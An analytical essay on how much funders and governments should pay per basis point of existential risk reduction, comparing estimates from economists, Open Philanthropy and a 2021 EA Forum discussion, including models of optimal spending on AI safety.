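Some forecasters think extinction is much less likely than Ord does. In 2022, the group that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) spent four months estimating catastrophic risks. An analyst then applied Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' estimates, using $7 million per American life and a discount rate of 3%. The last column below shows the results converted to basis points.

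| Extinction by | Forecast risk | Value to the US of removing 1% of the risk | Value per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | $1.9 billion | $190 billion |
| 2050 | 0.3% | $34.5 billion | $115 billion |
| 2100 | 1% | $27.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

A basis point of risk reduction is worth about a seventh as much for 2100 as for 2030, because the analyst treats the deaths as happening at the end of each period and discounts their value. The forecast risk is 100 times higher for 2100, but the level of risk does not affect the value of a basis point in this calculation. Most of the Americans whose lives the calculation counts for 2100 have not been born yet.

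A low forecast limits the number of basis points that can be removed. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so even a perfect solution could remove only 38 basis points. The experts put it at 3%, or 300 basis points. A government that believed the experts would have nearly eight times as much to gain from eliminating the risk, and would probably find each basis point easier to remove.

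### Jones's model of optimal spending

How much a country should spend on reducing existential risk depends on both the value of a basis point and the cost of safety. Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to combine the two for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

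In the model, people have income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest. At the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case, there is a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which falls as spending rises. People choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where u is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of life after the period and β is a discount factor. The best choice satisfies

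u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) · βV

The left side is what people lose by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is what they gain from the extra chance of survival. They keep spending until the two are equal, like a funder whose budget does not bind.

Jones rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then s/(1 − s) equals the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of life measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for the first and 1% for the second. An American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, so the product is 1.8%. With these numbers, a country should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety even if it places no value on future generations.

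The full model gives higher answers. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with a wide range of inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the simulations, while in 33% the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

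These shares look too high for Jones's own value of life. At $85,000 per person, a year of American GDP is about $29 trillion. If that buys 25 basis points, each costs more than $1 trillion on average but is worth only $340 billion. Even the first and cheapest basis point would cost about $830 billion on Jones's curve. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, optimal spending in the baseline case would therefore be zero. The model seems to reach 15.8% because it includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The simulations use the same equation, so they probably overstate the case for spending too.

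Spending would pass the test if the risk were higher or safety were cheaper. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, the first basis point would cost about $170 billion, half of what it is worth.

The amount of risk reduction that money can buy is even more uncertain. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, was easy to justify. On his baseline curve, that sum would reduce risk by about an eighth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, the lower end of Zhang's range, it would buy 1,000 basis points if the price held. In the version published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

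*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses a related model that also implies society spends far too little. It compares a future with risky AI to one where people guarantee safety by permanently giving up part of their consumption. In the baseline case, AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year would be worth developing only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%.

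### What governments have paid so far

In *Existential AI risk*, a published reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more. But she questions whether losing all of humanity is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and whether a country will pay for safety that also benefits everyone else. She looks for evidence in spending on asteroid risk.

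By her estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion on planetary defence, including a successful 2022 test that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this halved the risk of an impact that would devastate the country, reducing it by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. Dividing the cost by the expected number of American lives saved gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes from Jones for comparison. The spending works out to $25 billion per basis point. Excluding smaller asteroids, which would destroy only a city, raises the price to about $42 billion.

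People may value survival highly even when spending is low. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Countries can also leave the expense to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects this free-riding to be a bigger problem for AI, because a country that ignores the risk can also gain an economic advantage.

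### Why rely on what present citizens would pay?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not use the far higher price that many people concerned with the long-term future would put on a basis point of risk reduction. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay scientists not to develop risky technologies. Most voters would reject this, so a democratic government could not sustain it.

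Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens would pay. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required American agencies to use it for major regulations. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that about 80% of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Their $400 billion programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if only the benefits to those people are counted.

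They expect this policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations, because either policy would fund the best projects and later projects reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%, or 100 basis points. Safer research that halves the first probability removes 50 basis points. Monitoring that halves the second would also remove 50 on its own, but only 25 after the first project has succeeded, so the two together remove 75 rather than 100.

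The main gap is in projects that help future generations but save few people today, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund these with whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion annually. In their view, anyone who wants to spend more should persuade other citizens to care more about the future.

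A critic on the EA Forum objected that cost-benefit tests matter to civil servants but bore or even repel many voters and politicians. The authors replied that the test should determine which projects a government funds, and that campaigners can use other arguments to win support. People may also misjudge what safety is worth to them. Sunstein (2026), in *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay*, defends the measure for respecting people's autonomy and welfare, but warns that it can reflect missing information and psychological biases. Both are likely when nobody has experienced the danger.

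### Why a philanthropist needs a lower number

A government that can raise taxes might reasonably pay as much as a basis point is worth to its citizens, but a philanthropist would run out of money long before prices reached that level. The programme that Shulman and Thornley recommend costs $40 billion per basis point if it removes 10 basis points of risk, and $8 billion per basis point if it removes 50. It could be an excellent use of public money, but a foundation that spent its entire $50 billion at those prices would remove only about one to six basis points. On the earlier illustrative logarithmic curve, the same money would remove 393.

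In the interview, Shulman says the benefits of reducing existential risk are probably more than 1,000 times the cost. At that ratio, if a basis point of reduction is worth $130 billion, it would cost less than $130 million.

A donor also has no reason to value Americans' lives at what Americans would pay. If health charities could keep saving lives at $5,000 each, $340 billion would save 68 million people, compared with an expected 800,000 from reducing existential risk by one basis point. Khorton's $3.5 billion is therefore the more relevant limit for a donor who cares only about people alive today.

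Even for governments, the figures apply only to small changes in risk. At $340 billion per basis point, eliminating a 10% risk (1,000 basis points) would be worth $340 trillion, or almost 12 years of American GDP. People who would each pay $1,000 to avoid one basis point of risk could not pay $1 million to avoid 1,000 basis points.

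## The 2021 EA Forum exercise and its answers

A philanthropist who needs a funding bar can ask people who know the available projects how much they would pay for a basis point of risk reduction. Zhang did this in the 2021 forum thread, where anyone could read the earlier answers and reply using any method. Seven people, including Zhang, gave prices, which ranged from $25 million to $1 billion per basis point. Khorton and Sempere started from the value of lives, and William Kiely worked backwards from someone else's opinion of the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang, Oliver Habryka, Simon Skade and Zach Stein-Perlman tried to judge what the next grants would achieve.

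### Zhang's tiers

Zhang did not give a single price. His answer depended on how urgent a project was and how much anyone knew about it.

| Estimated cost per basis point | What Zhang would do |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is resilient |
| $300 million | Lean towards funding it if it is time-sensitive, and otherwise do more research first |
| $1 billion | Lean against funding it now, but pay for research and early development |
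| Far above $10 billion | Decline it, and usually avoid researching it in depth |

An estimate is resilient if further research is unlikely to change it much. Requiring resilient estimates rules out many small projects. A reader asked whether Zhang would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, which is the same price per basis point. He said he would in principle, but he didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate of such a small effect.

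Zhang had several reasons to spend a little on projects that cost $1 billion per basis point. Research might show that they were better than they looked. The field might also receive more money and become willing to pay more per basis point. And if the case for a project was simple, a government or a billionaire outside the movement might eventually pay for it. Suppose a philanthropist spends $5 million on early work that gives a 10% chance that a government will fund a $1 billion project that removes one basis point. The philanthropist then pays $50 million per expected basis point.

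Zhang made a similar exception at the top of the scale for a hypothetical $100 trillion plan guaranteed to solve AI risk. If that risk is 10%, as Ord estimated, the plan would remove 1,000 basis points at $100 billion each. Zhang thought the plan's size and certainty would make it worth researching, but that effective altruists should not pay for the plan itself.

The $100 million figure came from a project that Zhang declined to name. People had thought funding it was a bad idea, and a few years later they thought it was a good one, although as far as he knew they had learned nothing important about it in between. If the project had not changed, the funding bar probably had, and the project's cost per basis point must have been close to the bar when people changed their minds.

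To turn this into a price, Zhang needed his own estimate of how much risk the project would remove. Suppose the project cost $20 million and he thought it would remove a fifth of a basis point, a price of $100 million per basis point. If the grantmakers who came to favour it expected it to remove only a twentieth of a basis point, they were accepting a price of $400 million per basis point. Zhang suspected that he was more optimistic about the project than they were, and he mentioned the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of the option that looks best. He therefore set his other tiers higher, and raised them further because he expected more money to become available than the $100 million figure implied.

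Zhang had also discussed the question privately. A friend who started from the total money available got similar or slightly lower prices, and a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker other than Habryka gave similar ones.

### Habryka's $1 billion and Skade's $154 million

Habryka, then one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, gave what he called a very rough gut estimate of $1 billion. He was sure that existing grants reduced risk more cheaply than that, but doubted they could expand drastically without becoming much less cost-effective. He thought the right price at the margin was probably higher, because the field seemed to have plenty of money but less of the other things it needed.

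This is a good reason to set the bar well above the average cost of existing grants, but it doesn't determine how far above. Someone with the same view of the field could have answered $300 million or $3 billion.

Skade estimated how much existential risk over the next century would rise if effective altruists lost part of an assumed $50 billion, a method that makes the assumptions easier to inspect. The last column of the table below divides the extra money lost in each row by the extra risk.

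| Money lost | Skade's estimate of the risk | Implied price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

Skade took his price from the first loss, assuming that risk would rise in a roughly straight line over that $2 billion.

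The last column, read from the bottom up, shows how the price changes as the budget grows. The price is $60 million over the first $30 billion of spending and $83 million over the next $10 billion. It then rises by 85%, to $154 million, over the last $10 billion. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, it would rise by only about 40% over the same range. Skade may have had a reason to think that good projects were about to run out, but people also find it hard to imagine how a small loss would change the world. If he underestimated the effect of losing $2 billion, $154 million is too high.

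His price covers only catastrophes in the next hundred years. Skade noted that if there is a probability z of an existential catastrophe after that, the price of reducing total risk is the original price divided by 1 − z. A project that prevents a catastrophe this century achieves less if another one is likely to follow. If z is 50%, the price rises from $154 million to $308 million.

### Stein-Perlman's reversal test

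Stein-Perlman began with $50 million, which he felt comfortable saying could buy a basis point of risk reduction if the funder spent it well on a mix of AI alignment research, AI governance research and efforts to bring more people into the field. He allowed $100 million for longtermist funding as a whole (philanthropy that aims to improve the long-term future) because funders spend some of that money less well.

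He then applied a reversal test, which asks whether a person would accept the same trade in the opposite direction. If a basis point costs $100 million, taking $100 million away from the field in exchange for one basis point should do no harm. Stein-Perlman was sure he would refuse that trade. He pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history, and thought $100 million could achieve much more than one basis point if grantmakers allocated it reasonably well. When he looked for a sum he would not be keen to trade in either direction, he halved his first answers, to $25 million of well-directed money or $50 million of longtermist funding as funders actually spend it.

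The wording probably mattered because he was uncertain. Suppose someone thinks a basis point could cost anything from $10 million to $60 million. They will choose a sum near the top of that range if asked what they are comfortable calling enough, and one near the bottom if asked what they are comfortable giving up for a basis point. The price they need is somewhere in between, where they are indifferent between the money and the basis point.

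Stein-Perlman suspected that other people's answers were too high for the same reason. That may not apply to Zhang, who said he was comfortable funding projects at $100 million per basis point. The amount a funder is comfortable paying is below the most it would pay, so caution made Zhang's figure an underestimate of his limit.

The reversal test can introduce its own bias. People usually dislike a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, and taking money from working organisations makes them think of cancelled projects and lost jobs. A participant who replied to Stein-Perlman shared some of his reluctance, but felt much better about taking the money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from existing organisations. Taking it from reserves is closer to what a funding bar should measure, because if an organisation lost $100 million, a sensible funder would replace the money for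 its best work and cut something less valuable elsewhere. Skade also asked about losses, but from the movement's total wealth, and his price was three times Stein-Perlman's $50 million.

The two estimates also covered different pools of money. Stein-Perlman thought the figure would be substantially higher than $100 million if it covered all of effective altruism's spending, because money for causes such as global health does little to reduce existential risk. Skade's $50 billion was the whole movement's money. If only half of the $2 billion he imagined losing would have gone to existential risk, his answer implies about $77 million of existential risk money per basis point.

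### Two medians from overlapping answers

Two attempts to combine the answers produced prices that differed by more than a factor of two. Vasco Grilo, another EA Forum writer, wanted a benchmark for judging a climate charity fund, so he collected six estimates and converted them to basis points per billion dollars.

| Source | bp/G$ | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 0.05 | $20 billion |
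| An anonymous person | 1 | $1 billion |
| Habryka | 1 | $1 billion |
| Zhang | 3.33 | $300 million |
| Skade | 6 | $154 million |
| Kiely | 10 | $100 million |

The median of the six numbers is 2.17 basis points per billion dollars, the average of the middle two (1 and 3.33). That is about $460 million per basis point.

SoGive's list, compiled by its researcher Spencer Ericson, has eight sources: Grilo's six, Stein-Perlman and Sempere. The median of its main column is $1 billion per basis point. The two added answers cancel out in the median, because Stein-Perlman's is very low and Sempere's is in the trillions, so the difference from Grilo's figure comes from two other choices.

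The median depends partly on how ranges are counted. SoGive listed Zhang's figure as $300 million to $1 billion, while Grilo used only $300 million. Counting both ends of every range in SoGive's column as separate answers gives SoGive's median of $1 billion. Counting each source once, with Zhang at $300 million, lowers the median to $650 million.

The median also depends on the choice of unit. The middle two of Grilo's six figures are $300 million and $1 billion per basis point, so averaging them in dollars gives a median of $650 million. Averaging them in basis points per billion dollars gives $460 million, because that method gives more weight to the lower price.

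Although the two extra answers cancel out, either one alone would have changed the result.

| Answers included | Median price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Grilo's six, averaged in bp/G$ | $460 million |
| Grilo's six, averaged in dollars | $650 million |
| Grilo's six and Stein-Perlman | $300 million |
| Grilo's six and Sempere | $1 billion |
| All eight, counted once each and averaged in dollars | $650 million |

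Grilo had good reason to leave out Sempere's and Khorton's figures, which started from the value of lives and so were upper limits on what to pay. Open Philanthropy's $20 billion doesn't fit well either. A commenter on Grilo's analysis objected that the figure described the last money the organisation would ever spend, while the forum respondents were describing grants in 2021. Grilo thought it was so high mainly because Open Philanthropy had meant it to be conservative. The median of his other five figures is $300 million.

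SoGive also published a range of $100 million to $5.17 billion. These are the medians of two further columns, one for highly cost-effective projects and one for upper bounds. The upper-bound column contains only four numbers, so its median is the average of the middle two, Kiely's $340 million and Zhang's $10 billion. Averaging the same two estimates in basis points per billion dollars gives 1.52, or about $660 million per basis point, so changing the unit lowers the top of the range by a factor of nearly eight.

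The choice of median made no difference to Grilo's assessment of the climate fund. He estimated that the fund reduced existential risk by 0.64 basis points per billion dollars, or about $1.6 billion per basis point, which is above both his median of $460 million and SoGive's of $1 billion. The choice would matter for a project costing $700 million per basis point, which would pass only on SoGive's median.

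### SoGive's proposed standard

SoGive converted its $1 billion median to pounds and suggested a tentative "Longtermist Gold Standard" of £750 million per basis point, modelled on its existing benchmark of £5,000 per life saved. SoGive (2021) wanted that benchmark to be demanding but achievable for some charities. It also left a gap between the benchmark and its estimates for the best charities, so that those estimates could change without every charity failing.

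The £750 million standard has no such basis, because SoGive didn't have estimates for a set of existential risk charities to calibrate it against. A threshold of $1 billion per basis point would accept work 20 times less cost-effective than the best projects if those cost $50 million per basis point, and would reject everything if they cost $2 billion. A reader proposed first estimating the cost-effectiveness of projects, then funding the best for a year and using the results to set the next year's threshold. That would be closer to how SoGive set its original benchmark.

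The same reader asked why SoGive preferred the median of forum answers to a figure consistent with £5,000 per life. Ericson replied that the figure calculated from lives had looked like an outlier and came from a completely different method. SoGive guessed that the forum answers were so much lower because respondents had reduced them to allow for uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that most respondents were estimating how much risk reduction money could buy, while SoGive had calculated the value of survival.

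SoGive was cautious about using the threshold because most longtermist projects publish no estimate of their cost-effectiveness, and outside evaluators have no clearly reliable way to produce one. It suggested applying the threshold to whole categories, such as projects in Europe that reduce AI risk, and said the estimates were not robust enough for the most important decisions.

### How much the answers can show

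The respondents chose to take part, and forum readers who thought existential risk was nearly impossible to reduce had little reason to price a basis point. This probably pushed the answers down. The respondents also belonged to the same movement and could see the same few funders at work. Stein-Perlman compared his answer with Zhang's in his reply. Skade encouraged readers to write down their own estimates before scrolling to his, but the format didn't require it.

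Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information overlapping answers contain. If n answers have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With seven answers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 7/4, or fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation in this case, but even a modest one would remove most of the benefit of asking seven people.

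Skade's question shows that the respondents' answers depend on differences in risk that people probably can't judge by intuition. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10% and that it rises steadily as the movement loses its last $2 billion. Habryka's $1 billion per basis point implies that the risk would rise to 10.02%. Skade's answer implies 10.13%, Zhang's $100 million implies 10.20%, and Stein-Perlman's $25 million implies 10.80%.

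The answers are still useful for excluding extremes. Four people who approached the question in different ways all put the next basis point at $1 billion or less, although Habryka thought the marginal price might be higher. A funder with no better evidence could reasonably question a project that costs $50 billion per basis point, but a median of $460 million would not be a good reason to reject one that costs $600 million.

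### Zhang's warning about copied numbers

In September 2022, Zhang added a warning to the thread that his range of $100 million to $1 billion was off-the-cuff and not at all robust. He thought people with little time could reasonably use it for rough decisions, partly because others had independently reached similar numbers, though some people he respected had different ones. But he worried that a large secondary literature or major decisions based on his figures would probably cause information cascades, in which people adopt earlier judgements instead of forming their own. Their agreement then looks like new evidence when it is mostly repetition.

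People had already begun to reuse the numbers. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes a private document in which Thomas Kwa, another member of the movement, priced many kinds of work by reasoning backwards from Zhang's estimate. Grilo's and SoGive's medians both include Zhang's answer. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, used his own median again, expressed as a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. All four figures depend partly on Zhang's guess about one unnamed project, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

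Funders can create a similar problem by copying one another. Sempere warns that if each funder takes another's refusal as a sign of hidden information, a good project may go unfunded even though nobody has found a flaw in it.

Zhang also tentatively guessed that there were more reasons to think his figures understated the cost of reducing risk than overstated it, which would normally justify a more lenient bar. But he thought that overspending on marginal projects did more harm than underspending, which favours a stricter one, and he left the range unchanged.

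He gave no argument for the second claim, but the earlier logarithmic example supports it. A funder with $10 billion should use a bar of $110 million per basis point. Suppose projects appear in random order and the funder accepts every one that meets the bar until its money runs out. The table compares the correct bar with bars half and twice as high.

| Bar per basis point | Money spent | Risk reduction | Money left |
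|---|---|---|---|
| $55 million | $4.5 billion | 170 bp | $5.5 billion |
| $110 million | $10 billion | 240 bp | None |
| $220 million | $10 billion | 147 bp | None |

At the most lenient bar, projects costing a total of $21 billion pass, and together they would remove 309 basis points of risk. The funder can afford fewer than half of them, and because it picks them in random order, it misses many of the best. The strict bar removes more risk and leaves over half the budget for later. The result could change if the funder's error were much larger than a factor of two. The strict bar's advantage would also shrink if a catastrophe came before the funder could spend the remaining money.

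### Later surveys

SoGive recommended surveying funders, charities and experts to get a better figure. Sempere suggested a Delphi process, in which participants separately write down their estimates and reasons, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. The survey would also need to specify whose money would be spent, and could ask every participant Stein-Perlman's question in both directions.

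Two later surveys asked related questions, but neither asked for a price per basis point. In one, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of different achievements. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses. Most of the excluded responses came from people who had failed a question testing whether they understood the task. The basic unit of value was one additional technical researcher from a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. The median respondent considered one such researcher as valuable as giving a good grantmaker another $125,000.

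Converting this to a price per basis point requires an estimate of how much risk one researcher removes, which the survey does not provide. The price is $12.5 million if each researcher removes one microdoom, since a hundred of them would then remove a basis point, and $125 million if each removes a tenth of a microdoom.

Some of its other results suggest that respondents struggled with unfamiliar quantities. Their median answers implied that a five-point improvement in American AI policy was worth about as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million. One commenter found this extremely implausible given the power of the US government. The blogger mostly agreed, but noted that some influential think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million. The blogger's rounded value for a researcher was $100,000, and another commenter said that adding one person to a MATS cohort cost only a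 quarter or a fifth of that. That would make the programme a bargain, unless the extra person is less capable than the average graduate or others have already paid for much of their preparation.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with the middle half of answers ranging from 14% to 50%. This disagreement alone could produce very different prices. A $500 million project that removed a hundredth of the risk would cost about $36 million per basis point for someone who put the risk at 14%, and $10 million for someone who put it at 50%.

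The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or less effort into various problems. A critic noted that some people might have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one, so a vote for "more" could mean different things. The same critic worried that widely read memos had influenced the answers, much as earlier replies on the forum may have influenced later ones. The organisers thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

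In their memos, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding back AI safety. Habryka had said something similar in 2021 when he explained why a basis point might be worth more than $1 billion. If money can't quickly produce more capable people, the next basis point may cost far more than past grants suggest.

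## Inferring the bar that a funder already applies

People who struggle to name a price may still reveal one when they decide what to fund. If a funder pays $20 million for a project that removes a tenth of a basis point of existential risk, it has paid $200 million per basis point, so its bar is at least that high. If it then turns down a $30 million project that would have removed the same amount, its bar is probably below $300 million. Zhang reached the $100 million figure in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* by reasoning this way about a single project.

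As in Zhang's case, an analyst can infer the bar from a funder's decisions only if they know how much risk the funder expected each project to remove. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a funder may doubt the applicant or lack the time to investigate. Dividing the cost of a whole programme by all the risk it removed gives an average, which may be well below the price of the last basis point.

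### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy's $20 billion per basis point is unusual because the funder made the estimate itself. Ajeya Cotra explained in the January 2021 interview with Wiblin and Harris that, as in global health, the foundation should each year fund everything that does more good than the last dollar it will ever give away, and keep the rest. Open Philanthropy's main funders wanted to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes, so they might not give the last dollar for several decades.

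The global health staff already had a candidate use for that dollar. The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to people in extreme poverty, who are roughly 100 times poorer than the average American. There are so many of them that GiveDirectly could give away all of Open Philanthropy's money about as effectively as it gives now. The last health dollar should therefore do at least as much good as a cash transfer. Cotra wanted an equivalent for existential risk, a single large project that could take billions of dollars with roughly constant returns.

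She looked for it in biosecurity, where research is expensive and there are many scientists a funder could pay to do useful work. AI safety seemed more cost-effective, but the field was small and most of the work was thinking, so it was unclear whether a funder could spend that much on it. Open Philanthropy had also looked at climate change and judged it substantially less promising than either.

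The project was to speed up the response to new pathogens. Developing a vaccine or antiviral drug and starting to distribute it took between several months and a year, and Cotra thought heavy spending could reduce this to a month or a few weeks. The money would pay for stockpiles of broad-spectrum vaccines, which target a feature shared by a whole family of viruses and so might work against an engineered strain. It would also pay for tools to sequence a virus as soon as the first person caught it, map its proteins and predict which molecules would bind to them.

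Cotra assumed that the world would eventually develop this ability anyway, and that the money would bring it forward by several months to a year. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the world would avoid part of one year's existential risk from pandemics. The calculation has this structure:

cost per basis point = C / (10,000 × p × t × f)

Here C is the cost of the programme, p is the annual probability of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic, t is the number of years gained, and f is the share of the risk that a faster response would prevent. Cotra did not give the inputs in the interview, so the values below are invented. Suppose the risk is 3% over a century, or 3 basis points a year. Gaining one year and preventing half of that year's risk removes 1.5 basis points, so a $30 billion programme costs $20 billion per basis point. If the risk is 0.3% over the century, the same programme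 costs $200 billion per basis point.

Cotra's result was about $200 trillion per world saved, which she called quite good in the scheme of things. She compared it to everyone in the world working on the problem for about 18 months, whereas saving the world might be worth decades of global output. The 18 months imply an annual output of about $133 trillion, which is roughly right after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, world output was about $85 trillion in 2020, so $200 trillion is closer to 28 months of output.

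### What a conservative estimate is good for

Open Philanthropy meant the estimate to be conservative, because it expected to spread its money over several areas and thought AI safety was more cost-effective than biosecurity. The estimate was meant to help it decide how to divide its money between existential risk and other causes. If existential risk projects could do nothing useful with twice the budget, there would be little reason to give them more. Cotra wanted to know whether such projects could spend all of Open Philanthropy's money reasonably well if they had to.

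For that decision, it is enough to know the least that a large sum could achieve. This minimum is much less useful for choosing grants. If Open Philanthropy could always buy basis points at $20 billion each, it should never pay more than that, so its bar is at most $20 billion, but it could still be $5 billion or $100 million. In the forum discussion, Zhang asked why anyone would want an upper limit on the bar, since a lower limit would be more useful. A funder that knew its last dollars could never buy a basis point for less than $200 million could safely fund every project that bought one for less.

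This explains most of the gap between $20 billion and Zhang's own figures. A participant replying to him expected Cotra to be substantially more optimistic than $20 billion per basis point, and saw $20 billion as a very robust minimum for comparison with near-term causes. However, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy was finding substantially fewer opportunities to reduce existential risk than it wanted, and hoped to fund basically everything more cost-effective than its last dollar of spending. Zhang thought that projects just below the funding threshold were far more cost-effective than $20 billion per basis point. If both were right, the true bar was much lower than $20 billion, or something other than price was keeping those projects from being funded.

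Zhang suggested that grantmakers might be about 100 times less optimistic than he was about work on risks other than AI. If he thought a project cost $200 million per basis point, they would estimate $20 billion, and rejecting it would make sense. He sometimes heard people, though almost never grantmakers, say that they didn't really consider anything except AI an existential risk. He thought that if this was the real reason for the refusals, the movement had communicated badly and was wasting the people who worked on other risks.

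Cotra had also begun a second estimate, for AI. It would cover about ten projects that could each take a tenth of the money, rather than one huge project, and it would be a best guess at what Open Philanthropy would actually fund. A best guess is closer to what a grantmaker needs, although urgent work may call for a different bar.

### Does $20 billion per basis point beat global health?

The participant who defended the estimate also claimed that even $20 billion per basis point was far better than GiveWell's charities. Zhang checked this by counting only people alive today:

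$20 billion × 10,000 / 8 billion people = $25,000 per life

That is about five times the $5,000 it costs to save a life through the best health charities, so on this measure the claim is false. Zhang added that the comparison was very rough, because existential risk reduction also saves older people and people in richer countries. Zhang guessed that the two might still be within a factor of ten.

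He also thought that $25,000 per life might be slightly better than cash transfers. Figures used in 2021 support this. GiveWell estimated that giving $4,250 to a charity eight times as effective as GiveDirectly did as much good as saving a young child's life, which implies that the same benefit would cost $34,000 through GiveDirectly. The two causes' fallback options were therefore about equally good for present people, even though Cotra had not designed hers to help them.

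At $5,000 per life, $20 billion given to health charities would save four million lives, while spending it to reduce existential risk by one basis point would save 800,000 present lives in expectation. The risk reduction is the better purchase if the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing count for more than 32 billion present lives. A donor who expects humanity to last for thousands of years and values future lives equally will easily reach that number, unless saving lives today also makes future generations larger.

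Zhang preferred the basis point but pointed out that this was a value judgement. The other participant conceded this and made a narrower claim, that people who think the long-term future matters a lot should also accept that efforts to protect it could use at least $10 billion highly effectively. This is a reasonable reading of Cotra's result if her model of the pathogen programme is roughly correct.

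### Kiely's calculation from the Long-Term Future Fund

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that he would rather donate to the Long-Term Future Fund than to the effective altruism movement's global health fund, and that he expected the former to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective. William Kiely asked what a basis point of existential risk reduction would cost if Todd was right.

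Kiely assumed that the global health fund was as good as GiveWell's top charities and could do as much good as saving a child's life for $4,250. A catastrophe would kill eight billion people, so preventing one basis point of risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation. At the global health price, that would cost:

800,000 × $4,250 = $3.4 billion

If the Long-Term Future Fund was 10 times as cost-effective, it could achieve the same for $340 million, and if it was 100 times as cost-effective, for $34 million. Kiely summarised this range as about $100 million. The calculation divides roughly $3.4 billion, almost exactly the figure Khorton got from the value of present lives, by Todd's multiplier.

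Kiely warned twice that this was the wrong method, describing it as writing the bottom line first. A proper estimate would first assess how the fund's grants affect existential risk and then compare them with global health. Kiely took the comparison as given and solved for the risk reduction, so the answer contains no information about the grants beyond whatever Todd had in mind when he chose his numbers.

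It also assumes that the grants do good only by saving people from extinction in the next century. Kiely noted that they might also prevent smaller catastrophes, and that Todd might have included the value of future generations. In either case, the grants would need to remove less risk to justify Todd's multiplier, so each basis point would cost more.

The size of this correction depends on how much Todd valued the future. The table repeats Kiely's calculation with different values for preventing extinction, measured in lives.

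| Preventing extinction is worth | Price if the fund is 100 times as good | Price if it is 10 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion lives | $34 million | $340 million |
| 80 billion lives | $340 million | $3.4 billion |
| 8 trillion lives | $34 billion | $340 billion |

The last row shows how little we can infer from a multiplier without knowing the values behind it. Someone who gave equal weight to 8 trillion future people and thought the fund was only 100 times as good as global health would have to believe that it paid $34 billion per basis point, far more than anyone in the forum discussion thought existing grants cost. Todd probably did not reach his range by multiplying such numbers. He may have reduced the multiplier because he was unsure about the fund's effects, or he may have compared the two funds by overall impression.

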